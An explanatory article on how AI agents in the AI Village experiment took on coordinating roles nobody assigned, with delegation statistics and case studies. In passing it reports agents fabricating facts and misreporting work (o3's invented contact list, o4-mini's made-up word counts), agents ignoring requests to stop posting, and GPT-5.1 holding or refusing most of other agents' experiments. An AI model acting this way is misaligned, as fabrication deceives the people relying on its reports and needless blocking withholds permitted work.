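# Self-appointed coordinators among frontier models in the AI Village experiment

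## How the AI Village works

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from competing developers share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for a charity or putting on an event. The nonprofit Sage has run it since April 2025 through AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent is one continuing copy of a model, with its own computer, internet connection, accounts and memory. Sage's staff set the goal and then mostly watch, and they usually put nobody in charge. Some agents take charge anyway by handing out tasks, keeping the shared records or settling the plan, and others go along. A self-appointed coordinator is an agent that organises the work of others although nobody assigned, elected or trained it to do so.

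How long an agent can remain a coordinator depends partly on technical factors, mainly what it sees before it acts and how much of the previous day's work it can still see.

### Origins

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, came up with the idea. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving each of 100 agents a computer, letting them pursue their own goals in their own ways, and streaming the whole process. Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* dates his proposal to Sage to August 2024. He valued the project as a sort of anti-benchmark. The designers of an ordinary test break a problem into pieces before the model sees it, but agents in the Village have to work out for themselves what a vague goal requires. In a group, someone has to break the goal down, and an agent that does this for the others is already partly coordinating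 them.

Sage's trial was much smaller than Kokotajlo had proposed, with four agents running for about two hours a day. It also departed from his plan by giving the agents one shared goal, to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The first four agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Over the first season, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

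Staff kept the number of agents at four by swapping weaker models for stronger ones. According to AI Digest's timeline of the Village, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April 2025, o3 replaced o1 a day later, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed for the whole season. So from the first month, newcomers joined work that other agents had already begun to divide up.

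In mid-2025 Sage still had only enough computing budget to run four agents for two hours a day, and three people maintained the project. Kokotajlo gave $100,000 so the agents could run longer each day.

### One agent's loop

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text. It needs software around it, known as scaffolding, to turn that text into clicks and keystrokes. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, a staff FAQ of June 2026, describes the cycle that this software runs for each agent:

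1. The Village server assembles a prompt. It opens with information that staff wrote about the agent's situation and tools, including a reminder of the current goal. The agent's memory follows, and then recent events: the latest chat messages, and the agent's own recent actions with the thoughts that accompanied them.
2. The model replies by choosing one tool from a menu. It might type some text, click at a pair of screen coordinates, run a command or send a message to the chat.
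3. The server carries out that one action and takes a screenshot.
4. The server sends a new prompt that includes the screenshot, and the cycle starts again.

A chat message therefore uses up a turn, just as a click does, so an agent that spends turns directing others has fewer for its own work. The request appears among the recent messages in the recipient's next prompt, but nothing in the loop Binksmith describes requires the recipient to comply.

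The prompt would eventually outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. To prevent this, the scaffolding encourages memory consolidation after every 40 actions, in which the agent uses a "consolidate" tool to write down everything worth remembering from its current context. The server adds this entry to the end of the agent's existing memory and starts a new session with the updated memory. Once the memory passes a certain length, the agent must rewrite all of it more briefly. Staff ask it to keep as much as it can, and they reject drastic cuts. The memory carries over when the goal changes, so habits from one goal can turn up in the next.

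The scaffolding is nearly the same for all agents. Gemini models get a few extra reminders about clicking and about making one tool call at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works only through typed commands. According to Binksmith, it sometimes has to ask other agents to do things for it in a graphical interface, so at least some of its requests come from this limitation rather than an attempt to lead. To test whether the scaffolding holds the agents back, staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in a setup built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies.

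Staff start each goal with a message in the chat. Most goals are collaborative or consist of parallel individual projects, some are competitions, and occasionally the agents choose their own. According to Binksmith, staff then send one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, typically to deal with a technical fault, understandable confusion or a large departure from the goal. Agents need staff approval before they contact people outside the Village who have not written to them first, but they can give each other work without it.

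### How a role lasts from one day to the next

The standing part of the prompt covers the situation, the tools and the goal. Binksmith does not mention it including a list of who does what. The models also do not learn from their days in the Village as a person would, because the same trained network answers every prompt and only the text it receives changes. If an agent organised the others on Monday, the arrangement survives on Tuesday only if it is recorded in a memory note, the chat, or a shared document that somebody opens.

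Memory notes are the most dependable of these, because every prompt includes them. The followers' notes matter as much as the leader's. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a public page on one of Anthropic's newer models, reproduces part of a note that this agent wrote on the evening of 24 November 2026, ten working days into a shared project. The agent reminded itself that "Fable" (most likely Claude Fable 5, the other agent of that name) had closed the day, that it should wait silently the next morning until she opened the new one, and that nobody should repair a disputed set of entries before she had ruled on them. It is unclear from the note how Fable came to hold that position, but the position is already in place in any session that starts from the note.

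Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the Village's daily runs, distinguishes two ways that compressing such notes can go wrong. The simpler one is forgetting. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again, and an agent could lose a coordinating role the same way. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the second failure as harder to notice. After several rounds of summary, only the conclusion remains, and the agent treats it as settled. Claude Opus 4.5 described this as "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." If one agent provisionally keeps a list because it happened to start it, repeated summaries could likewise omit that history, and the arrangement could come to be treated as settled.

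Shared documents and code repositories hold more than a memory note can, but agents have to open them, and Kozobarich found that they often do not. They write onboarding guides and never point newcomers to them, and they record lessons that they later rediscover. A tracker or plan probably keeps its author central only while other agents keep using it. Having its address in their notes helps. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces part of the memory that the model wrote on 4 December 2026. The memory opens with the agent's email address, the shared repository, the working hours and the current goal before turning to the agent's own project.

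The chat is the least reliable way to carry information over long periods, because the prompt holds only recent messages. An agent can use a search tool to ask about a range of dates, and another AI model answers after reading the full chat transcript for that period, but the agent first has to realise that there is something to look up. A newcomer has no memory of the Village, so it can find out who has been organising what only from the chat and any documents others mention there.

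### Growth since April 2025

As funding grew, staff began adding new models without removing old ones, though they still occasionally retired an agent. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky gives the examples of Grok 4, which could not manage the tools, and o3, which had repeatedly spread false information to the other agents for months. She counts 19 models and 16 goals between April and December 2025.

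The working day doubled in the summer of 2026. Binksmith's FAQ listed it as four hours in mid-June, and the copy of the FAQ on the AI Village newsletter's site listed it as eight by late July.

| Date | Agents | Hours each weekday | Other changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | 2 | Viewers can write in the chat | Tekofsky |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3, from 18 July | Staff close the chat to viewers in mid-2025 | Tekofsky; AI Digest |
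| October to December 2025 | 10, then 11 | 4, from 22 October | The first text-only agent joins | Tekofsky; AI Digest |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | Staff usually split the chat into #best and #rest | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | | Kozobarich |
| November 2026 | Up to 38 | 8 | A shared project after months of individual goals | AI Digest; AI Digest |

Accounts differ on when staff closed the chat. Tekofsky says it happened midway through a competition between merchandise stores that ran from 26 June to mid-July 2025, while Binksmith says viewers could write in the chat until August. Before the change, the public could help, distract or instruct the agents directly, so a plan from that period may have come from a human. Later plans are more likely to be the agents' own, though Binksmith adds that agents still read the web and occasionally receive emails with advice.

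Splitting the chat into two rooms changed which agents could coordinate which others. The #best room holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model. All other agents are in #rest. Staff wanted to watch the newest models without interference from weaker ones, and to compare how older and smaller models fare. The agents in each room have to divide the work among themselves, and a model can lose its place in #best when its developer releases a better one.

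The split is usual but not permanent. In a note from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 placed itself in a third room, #general. On 5 December, Claude Opus 4.5's page still listed it in #rest with fifteen other agents. AI Digest's chart of who directs whom, on Claude Fable 5.1's page, named 38 agents on 25 November, though some may no longer have been active. Fourteen were Claude models, twelve were from OpenAI, four were from Google, and the other eight were from DeepSeek, xAI and several other developers. The oldest was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, and the newest was GPT-6.1 Sol.

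Goals changed along with the line-up. For much of the second half of 2026, staff gave agents individual goals. From July, Claude Opus 4.5 had to gain subscribers for its newsletter, and from September, Claude Fable 5.1 had to write an AI safety paper and collect citations for it. On 11 November the agents began a common project, a census of AI agents operating across the internet. They proposed entries, checked each other's evidence and merged the results into one repository, which took a good deal of coordination. The goal for 1 to 11 December, "Maximize your own joy", required much less coordination, and Claude Opus 4.5 spent that period writing short essays.

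### What the record consists of

Anyone can replay past days on the Village website, which shows the chat beside the agents' screens. Visitors can also read the agents' memories and the reasoning behind their actions. Each agent has a public page with its current memory note, counts of its messages and requests to others, and a worksheet that it filled in alone on its first day. In one worksheet item, the agent places itself between leading the group and following others.

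Researchers can request AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In July 2026 it held about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots, from 31 agents. It numbers the Village's days from 2 April 2025. A changelog lists changes to prompts, tools and memory. Anyone comparing behaviour across months needs the changelog, because an agent could start organising others as a result of staff rewording its instructions. The dataset doesn't include the exact prompts, and Sage has not published the scaffolding's code, so outsiders can only partly check for such causes.

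Staff interpret this material in the AI Village newsletter, which published twelve pieces between August 2025 and July 2026, including a guest post by Kozobarich. The pieces cover telling episodes selected from far more activity than anyone has read, and Binksmith concedes that even staff miss a great deal. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, meaning they show what agents can do but not how often other agents would do it, particularly because nearly every model has only one copy there.

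The short histories on the website need more caution, because Claude models write them. Goal summaries on the 2025 timeline are labelled "Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so might contain inaccuracies". In late 2026 the stories on agent pages carried a similar label naming Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models also run as agents in the Village. The errors can be small. For example, the timeline gives about 25 people at the agents' event in a San Francisco park, while Tekofsky counts 23. AI Digest describes a more serious weakness in the dataset's summaries. The model that wrote them did not see inside the computer sessions, so a summary can reflect what agents announced in the chat and miss what the agents did on their machines. Agents sometimes misreport their own work, so one that announced a plan and assigned tasks could look like the organiser of work that never took place. AI Digest therefore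 advises researchers to treat an agent's account as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

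## What counts as a self-appointed coordinator, and how directing is counted

Agents sometimes announce plans that nobody carries out, so a definition of coordinating has to depend on how the other agents respond. An agent is a self-appointed coordinator, for a whole goal or part of one, if it meets two conditions:

1. It organises the work of others. It settles who does a task, when, to what plan or in which shared record, and at least some other agents then work that way.
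2. Nobody gave it the job, whether by assignment, vote or training.

Under this definition, an agent can be a coordinator without having a title or intending to lead. For example, an agent that starts a tracker for its own use becomes a coordinator once other agents begin taking their tasks from the tracker. An agent that hands out tasks has only tried to coordinate if everyone ignores them. Agents also coordinate to different degrees, and the same agent can do a lot of it during one goal and none during the next.

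The agent pages use "self-appointed" more loosely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the stories for AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* and *Gemini 3 Pro*, calls GPT-4.1 a "self-appointed Chief Compliance Officer" and Gemini 3 Pro a "self-appointed Senior Engineer". Each agent had chosen its own speciality, which need not change anyone else's work.

### Work, talk, belief and office

An agent can do most of the work without directing anyone. Claude Opus 4 reported completing 52 benchmark tasks in the summer of 2025, including 11 in one day. Over its whole stay, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, it made 4 requests of other agents and received 40. Tekofsky, in *The AI Village in Numbers*, credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with running most of the 2025 charity fundraiser. Yet a chart in AI Digest's *GPT-4o* covering that period shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a net delegation rate of −0.1, meaning it received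 slightly more requests than it made. Doing the central task can also lead to coordinating, if other agents start arranging their work around it.

Talking a lot is even weaker evidence. GPT-4.1 posted more messages per hour than any other agent of 2025, and most of the messages its page describes are about its own activity.

An agent can also influence what the others believe. Kozobarich notes that when one agent makes something up, others can write it down and base decisions on it. According to AI Digest's *o4-mini*, in May 2025 o4-mini gave precise word counts for the master draft of the group's story, which it had never opened and which probably did not exist. It withdrew the counts when a staff member pressed it. If the other agents had believed them, they would have planned from a false premise, but they would still have decided for themselves who did what.

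An agent that holds an official post fails the second condition, so Fine-Tuned Leader doesn't count, even though it constantly handed out work. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes how other agents trained it to do this, and staff then gave those agents the goal of following it.

The November 2026 census of AI agents probably belongs here too. GPT-5's memory note of 20 November, on AI Digest's *GPT-5*, lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as co-leads and Gemini 4 Carbon as tiebreaker, with a chat room where only they can post. GPT-5.1's note from the same day, on AI Digest's *GPT-5.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as sole lead and GPT-6 Astra as the main implementer and reviewer. The two followers disagree about the hierarchy, but the restricted room and the tiebreaker suggest formal positions. The notes also make it more likely that the "Fable" whose word Claude Fable 5.1 waited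 for each morning was Claude Fable 5.2 rather than the older Claude Fable 5.

### Borderline cases

One way to apply the definition is to imagine that the agent never sent its message or started its document. If every other agent would still have done the same tasks at the same time and in the same way, the agent did not coordinate them.

Status reports usually fail this test. On day 34, in early May 2025, GPT-4.1 found that o3 had locked some Gmail drafts. Over the next half hour, GPT-4.1 posted more than 40 nearly identical messages explaining that it was pausing its review. Nobody else's tasks would have been different without those messages. The lock did stop another agent's work, so o3 was coordinating in a small way. In a later case of pure reporting, described in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept posting "monitoring" lines during the census, including eight after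 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had asked it a second time to stop.

Requests for help are harder to classify. Binksmith describes the text-only DeepSeek-V3.2 asking another agent to click through a graphical program on its behalf. The request changes what the other agent does next, but it takes only a few minutes and serves DeepSeek's own task. It does not count as organising the group because the division of labour stays the same. It would count if DeepSeek regularly assigned parts of a joint project this way.

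Within minutes of arriving, o4-mini asked o3 for its current focus, next steps and blockers, and asked the rest of the team for similar updates. A manager might ask the same questions, but o4-mini said it was asking to get up to speed. It would have been coordinating if it had then used the answers to redistribute the work, but it left the next day, before it had much chance to do so.

An agent that only announces it will coordinate doesn't count either. In April 2025, o1 was waiting for two Claude agents to finish some fundraising research and wrote that afterwards "I'll coordinate next steps and wrap this all up". AI Digest's *o1* reports that it never did. AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* recounts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet began the same fundraiser by announcing a shared document for information about charities. That counts as coordinating only if the other agents put their findings there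 and chose from the list.

Tools can spread through the group without anyone directing it. Agents could not pass files between their separate computers, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote a script that cut a file into pieces of 2,000 characters, short enough to paste into the chat. AI Digest reports that the whole Village adopted it within hours. The script changed how agents sent files but not who did which task, so it falls just outside the definition.

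GPT-5.1 is the hardest case to classify because staff gave it part of the role. In July 2026 they assigned it the individual goal "Maximize ethical behavior inside the AI Village". It responded by setting up safety gates for another agent's experiments with unusual prompts. It also held formal votes on whether work should go ahead, most of which it recorded as a refusal or a hold. The goal gave GPT-5.1 a reason to concern itself with other agents' conduct, but its wording gave it no authority over them. To the extent that others waited for its approval, GPT-5.1 was a self-appointed coordinator of those experiments, though its goal gave it more justification than most such coordinators had.

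### The delegation count

Each agent's page has a "Directing" section that shows how often the agent directs others and how often others direct it. A bar chart gives a rate for each agent, on a scale from "gets directed" on the left to "directs others" on the right. Below it, a diagram places frequent directors at the top. Its arrows show who asked whom, with examples behind them. The page also gives the number of requests the agent made and received, and the shares that led to agreement and to action.

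AI Digest labels the chart "Delegations per hour each model was in the village" and gives no formula beside it. The numbers on AI Digest's *o3* make it possible to work one out. o3 made 192 requests and received 51 in 520 active hours:

- requests given: 192 ÷ 520 = 0.37 an hour
- requests received: 51 ÷ 520 = 0.10 an hour
- net delegation rate: 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27 an hour, which the chart rounds to +0.3

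The definition used here, delegations given minus delegations received, per active hour, is therefore inferred from the arithmetic. It also matches the published figures on the pages of other agents that have left the Village, including the +3.7 on AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*. The table applies it to eight agents, using the totals on each agent's page. The last column shows the agent's messages divided by the requests it gave.

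| Agent | Given | Received | Active hours | Net per hour, calculated | Net per hour, as shown | Messages per request given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 192 | 51 | 520 | +0.27 | +0.3 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 5 | 316 | +0.07 | +0.1 | 75 |
| o1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 355 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0.00 | 0.0 | none given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31 | 34 | 278 | −0.01 | 0.0 | 236 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 116 | 793 | −0.12 | −0.1 | 514 |
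| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 40 | 220 | −0.16 | −0.2 | 1,225 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 24 | 64 | −0.28 | −0.3 | 491 |

o3 directed others far more than any other agent in the table, yet it made only one counted request every 2.7 hours, or slightly more than one for each day it spent in the Village. Rounding matters when rates are this low. In its final memory note, o3 put its service at 587 hours, and dividing by that figure instead of 520 would lower its rate to +0.2.

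### Talking and directing in 2025

o3's page offers the broadest comparison for 2025, because o3 stayed from mid-April to the end of November. The next table puts the net rates from that page beside the number of chat messages each agent sent per hour, with the most talkative agents first.

| Agent | Messages per hour | Net delegation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.1 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | 41.2 | +0.4 |
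| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.1 | −0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.4 | −0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.2 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 0.0 |
| o3 | 13.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
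| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 talked the most and was the strongest net receiver of requests. o3 ranked eleventh of seventeen for talking, and it was the only agent with more than a few hours in the Village whose net rate rounds to above zero. Four of the five net receivers talked more than o3.

The content of the messages explains part of the gap. o3 made a counted request about once in every 38 messages, and GPT-4.1 about once in every 491. According to its page, GPT-4.1 sent 10 to 20 nearly identical status updates in quick succession and continued after viewers asked it to stop. GPT-4.1 also took only 55 computer actions an hour, compared with o3's 130, so it spent a much larger share of its turns on chat.

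Messages per hour are a poor measure even of how much a model tends to talk. Tekofsky attributes the chattiness of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini mostly to the scaffolding and to the speed of the developers' APIs, through which the Village reaches the models. A model that answers faster gets more turns in an hour. The delegation rate has the same problem because it is also hourly. Counting delegations per message partly avoids this, and by that measure o3's rate is about thirteen times GPT-4.1's.

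### Limits of the measure

o4-mini has the highest 2025 rate, +0.4, but it made only one request. It joined on 22 May 2025 and left the next day. Its page lists its active time as 3 hours, but this is rounded. It sent 103 messages at 41.2 an hour, which implies 2.5 hours, and one request in 2.5 hours is 0.4 an hour.

The same request raises doubts about the labelling. AI Digest does not explain on the agent pages how chat messages are classed as delegations, and its dataset lists no table of them. o4-mini's page shows only one delegation, though it describes o4-mini asking the entire team for updates. The labelling may leave out questions about status, or it may count a message to several agents once. Either rule would be reasonable, but they would produce different rankings. If requests for help count as delegations, an agent that often needs help could look like a director. DeepSeek-V3.2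 has the highest rate on the 2026 charts for #rest, at +1.0, but outsiders would have to read the messages to find out how many of its requests were for help.

A net rate also combines requests given and requests received into one number. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o both have a net rate of zero, although Claude Opus 4.1 gave or received 65 counted requests and GPT-4o none. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 each made about 0.09 requests an hour, so neither was more inclined to direct than the other. Their net rates are +0.1 and −0.3 because other agents made requests of GPT-4.1 more than twenty times as often as they did of Gemini 3 Pro. The rate of requests given is therefore a better measure of whether an agent took charge.

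Rates from different pages are not comparable, because the charts cover different periods. Each chart appears to include everyone who worked on the same goals as the page's agent, even if the two never met. For example, GPT-4.1's chart includes Claude Opus 4, although GPT-4.1 left on 22 May 2025, the day before Claude Opus 4 joined. Both worked on the goal described in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, which ran from day 45 to day 78.

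This affects o3's figure considerably. The figure is +0.9 on o4-mini's page, which seems to cover only the story goal, and +0.4 on the pages of GPT-4o and o1, which seem to cover only the fundraiser. On AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1*, which covers a model that arrived in August, it is +0.1. The +0.3 on o3's own page therefore averages a period in which o3 often directed others and a later one in which it seldom did.

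For agents still in the Village, the formula and the charts do not match. GPT-5 made 87 requests and received 116 in 1,841 hours, which gives −0.02, but its chart shows −0.2. It sent about 4 messages an hour over its whole stay, but its talk chart shows 1.0. Since that chart lists only agents in #rest, it probably covers only the time since staff split the chat. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has worked in both rooms, has a request score of +0.2 on Gemini 3 Pro's page, −0.1 on AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and −0.6 on GPT-5.1's page.

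All requests also count equally. Asking an agent to check a link counts as much as giving it a month's work, and an instruction that others follow for weeks counts only once.

The count probably leaves out influence that doesn't involve a request. o3's lock on the Gmail drafts held up GPT-4.1 for half an hour, but locking them was not a request. An agent that writes the plan or keeps the tracker can also determine what others do each day, yet its net delegation rate may be zero.

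## Three ways agents took charge: doing the central task, keeping the records, proposing the plan

An agent can steer others without asking them to do anything. In the Village, agents mostly managed this by doing the task that a whole goal depended on, keeping the records that others worked from, or proposing a plan before anyone else had one. Each method gave an agent a different kind of influence over the group, and each had limits.

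### Doing the central task

Nobody put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of the charity fundraiser of April and May 2025, and the agents made the early decisions together. According to Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village*, they spent the first days researching charities, with o1 making a comparison spreadsheet, and chose Helen Keller International after much deliberation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both tried to set up a JustGiving page to take donations, but according to Tekofsky only Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. It also opened a Twitter account and kept it active, sent out a press release, hosted a public question-and-answer session and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

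Claude Sonnet's donation page gave it some influence over the other agents, because their promotion had to lead there. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* is an appeal to readers to help "Claude Sonnet", with a target of $3,500, given as the cost of saving one child's life. A second page, JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, was for supporters in the EU who could not donate to the first. It was also in Claude Sonnet's name, although its text presented the campaign as the whole team's work. On the last day, 9 May, the forum post *Last Chance to Make a Difference!* listed a combined target of $7,000, twice the figure on the first page. The group's target was apparently based on that first figure, though the agents may have agreed on the figure in the chat beforehand.

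Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the fundraiser's main worker, but it coordinated the other agents only in deciding where they sent donors. Running the fundraiser would also have meant deciding which agent did what. The agents had divided the social media platforms among themselves, and Tekofsky does not credit that division to any one of them. o1 took Reddit, where it tried to build up a reputation until the site suspended it as a bot. Its replacement, o3, mostly made images. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had never created its fundraising page, another agent would probably have got one working eventually, and the others would have kept the same jobs. Much less would have been done, since nobody else kept up a working social media campaign.

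Claude 3.7 Sonnet's central role in the work gave other agents at least as much influence over its time as it gained over theirs. The role also helps to explain why they made far more requests of it than it made of them, since an agent that has shown it can do something is the obvious one to ask. In October 2025, when each agent had to build a personal website, Grok 4 spent days failing to operate the tools, and AI Digest reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and published Grok's site from scratch. In a later project, an interactive story, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created the code repository but left it private, so GPT-5.2 had to keep asking for access. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reports that the model agreed to 99% of the requests it received.

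AI Digest's *Holiday* describes a stronger case, from a short break between goals in August 2025. Staff suggested that the agents explore Twitter, but Claude Opus 4 reported an internal restriction against creating social media accounts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran into the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had its account from the fundraiser, with 476 followers, so the agents decided that it would post while the others wrote the content. They divided the work according to who had the account, which makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet a self-appointed coordinator even if it never sought the role. Its position weakened almost at once because o3 got through email verification and several bot checks and opened its own account.

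Doing a large share of the work does not give an agent this influence over the others when the tasks are separate. From mid-July to mid-August 2025, the agents had to design a benchmark for open-ended work and test themselves on it. Staff intervened after about ten days because the agents were spending almost all their time editing documents. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* describes Claude Opus 4 then producing working prototypes in about 25 minutes each, far ahead of the other agents. The others did not need these prototypes for their own tasks and carried on as before.

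In spring 2026, staff repeated the fundraiser with newer models. Tekofsky (2026) notes in *More capable AI, less money raised* that a Claude Opus model created the donation page this time. GPT-5.4 ran the Twitter account, which gained barely ten followers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 promoted the cause on a message board for AI agents. Several agents now shared the jobs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had combined, so less depended on any one agent.

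### Keeping the records

Each agent's files exist only on its own computer, which the agents worked out in May 2025 and had to rediscover in October. Joint work therefore has to go through online documents, forms and code repositories. Whichever agent creates one of them controls who can open it and often what goes into it.

o3 made this its speciality. AI Digest's summary of its stay says that it took on infrastructure from the very start, setting up the donation tracker and creating forms, and later publishing websites and running the automated scripts behind them. Tekofsky, writing just after the fundraiser, remembers it mainly for making images and mentions that several agents duplicated each other's work on tracking donations. Her account is the more reliable for those first weeks, because a Claude model wrote the summary months later with o3's whole career in view. The duplication matters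 too. When several agents each keep a tracker, nobody depends on any one of them.

#### The form that only o3 could open

By August 2025 the other agents did depend on one of o3's records. During the same break in which they planned their Twitter posts, the agents devised a "Global Data Mosaic", in which members of the public would send in photos along with temperature, noise and air quality readings. o3 built the Google Form for collecting these, and the others did work that depended on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted code to process the responses, Claude Opus 4 built a monitoring dashboard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to write some scripts. The form determined what data the rest of the project would handle, without o3 having to assign any of this work.

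o3 tested the form in a private browser window, found that it worked and posted the link, but every other agent got an error page. They tried four different addresses over the first day. AI Digest suggests that o3 was probably copying the address of the editing view instead of the public one. The next day a staff member found the correct link and pasted it into the chat. The form then loaded for everyone, but most of the agents could not type in it, apparently because of their version of the Firefox browser. o3 responded by starting another record, a spreadsheet listing each agent's browser setup.

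The form held up the project as completely as an order to stop, and o3 did not know that it was the cause, as everything looked fine on its own computer. In a later week, when staff asked the agents to help each other with recurring problems, o3 said that it tended to blame outside bugs instead of its own approach. It asked teammates to prompt it to check whether anyone else could reproduce a problem.

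#### Two long searches

o3 is best known for scrolling. AI Digest's summary describes a single hunt through a spreadsheet's version history for a document from 15 August, but the accounts of the individual goals show two separate searches.

The first was for a row labelled A-009, which had disappeared from the agents' Master Benchmark Scoresheet. On 30 July o3 began scrolling back through Google Sheets' version history to recover the row from a copy dated 27 July. The scrollbar kept jumping back to its starting position. According to AI Digest, o3 was still scrolling when the goal ended on 12 August.

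The second search, for the spreadsheet of browser setups, began on 18 August, when staff started a contest to complete as many games as possible in a week. o3 wanted to correct the spreadsheet's sharing settings and looked for it in Firefox's browsing history. According to AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!*, o3 reported throughout the five days that the file would turn up within the next screen or two, but it never did. The agents asked staff for help, but staff could not find the file either and suspected that o3 had invented it, as it had previously invented a contact list of 93 people. Tekofsky reports in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that the spreadsheet was real and that o3 had forgotten to name it.

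Neither search stopped the other agents from working. Claude Opus 4 passed 50 benchmark tasks while o3 was looking for one missing row, and during the games contest the browser spreadsheet belonged to a project that staff had already told the agents to drop. Keeping a record gives an agent influence over others only while they need what is in it, and o3 kept updating records after the others had stopped needing them. Tekofsky complains that it ignored prompts to work on the Village's goals and spent weeks on a master spreadsheet, which reached 856 rows. It coordinated nobody during those weeks. In one of her examples, o3 was formatting spreadsheets while the three other agents worked on an exhibition design, a game document and an app.

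#### Credentials and deployments

The clearest case of o3 organising others through records came in the last two weeks of October 2025, when the goal was to reduce global poverty. o3 created the strategy document, and GPT-5 created a "Poverty Action Hub" with a master spreadsheet of benefit programmes in several countries. Most agents could not open the shared files until the owner added each one by name as an editor. One agent still got error pages after o3 had added it.

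o3 then wrote the data format that each programme's eligibility rules had to follow, along with scripts to check them. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the rules for programmes in Nigeria and India, and Claude Haiku 4.5 later implementing the rules for all twelve programmes. o3 also built the core of the app that would tell people which benefits they could claim. An agreed format shapes a lot of work with few messages, because everyone who adds an entry has to comply with it or the software will not accept the entry. At this stage o3 fits the definition of a self-appointed coordinator better than at any other point in its record-keeping.

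The other agents depended on o3 even more to get the work online, and the results were worse. On 24 October o3 published the site with a broken link to a document about Brazil. It then uploaded a series of corrected versions, which the other agents checked one by one, and at the end of the day several agents were waiting to test the latest. After the weekend, staff told the agents that they had spent Friday verifying the same broken site and suggested that they divide up the work. Claude Opus 4.1 then built a separate benefits screener covering six countries and put it online itself, so it no longer relied on o3's site.

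On the last day of the goal, the agents needed to add two spaces to a configuration file in the project's repository. Claude Opus 4.1 corrected its own copy but lacked the credentials to upload it, and GPT-5 could not log in. o3 generated six access tokens, which are passwords that let a program make changes, but none worked. The agents blamed GitHub's copy button for cutting off the last few characters. AI Digest counts seven failed attempts to upload the change before the deadline. Several agents knew how to fix the file, but they all waited for o3 to produce a working token.

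A month later, o3 reported that it had accidentally overwritten the only copy of a new token while saving it, revoked the token and recorded the mistake in a risk register. The previous token would expire on 12 December, two weeks after o3's last day in the Village. o3 spent its final hours there putting together an archive and a recovery guide for the remaining agents. Its hold ended once another agent had the files, the links and a valid password, because o3's long familiarity with them no longer mattered.

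o3's delegation rate followed a different course from its record-keeping. The rate was highest in the spring of 2025 and had dropped by August, when the group began to run into o3's forms, formats and passwords. An agent that controls the only form doesn't need to ask anyone for anything.

#### Later record-keepers

GPT-5, which joined in August 2025, began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet as a shared scoreboard for the games contest. The spreadsheet ran into the usual problems with sharing permissions, but the agents could play without it, so it gave GPT-5 no control over them. In a later forecasting project, though, DeepSeek-V3.2 was left idle waiting for access to GPT-5's tracker. It had written scripts that would start within five seconds of GPT-5 posting the tracker's address, with no fallback if GPT-5 failed to deliver. AI Digest reports that the address never arrived and the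 scripts never ran.

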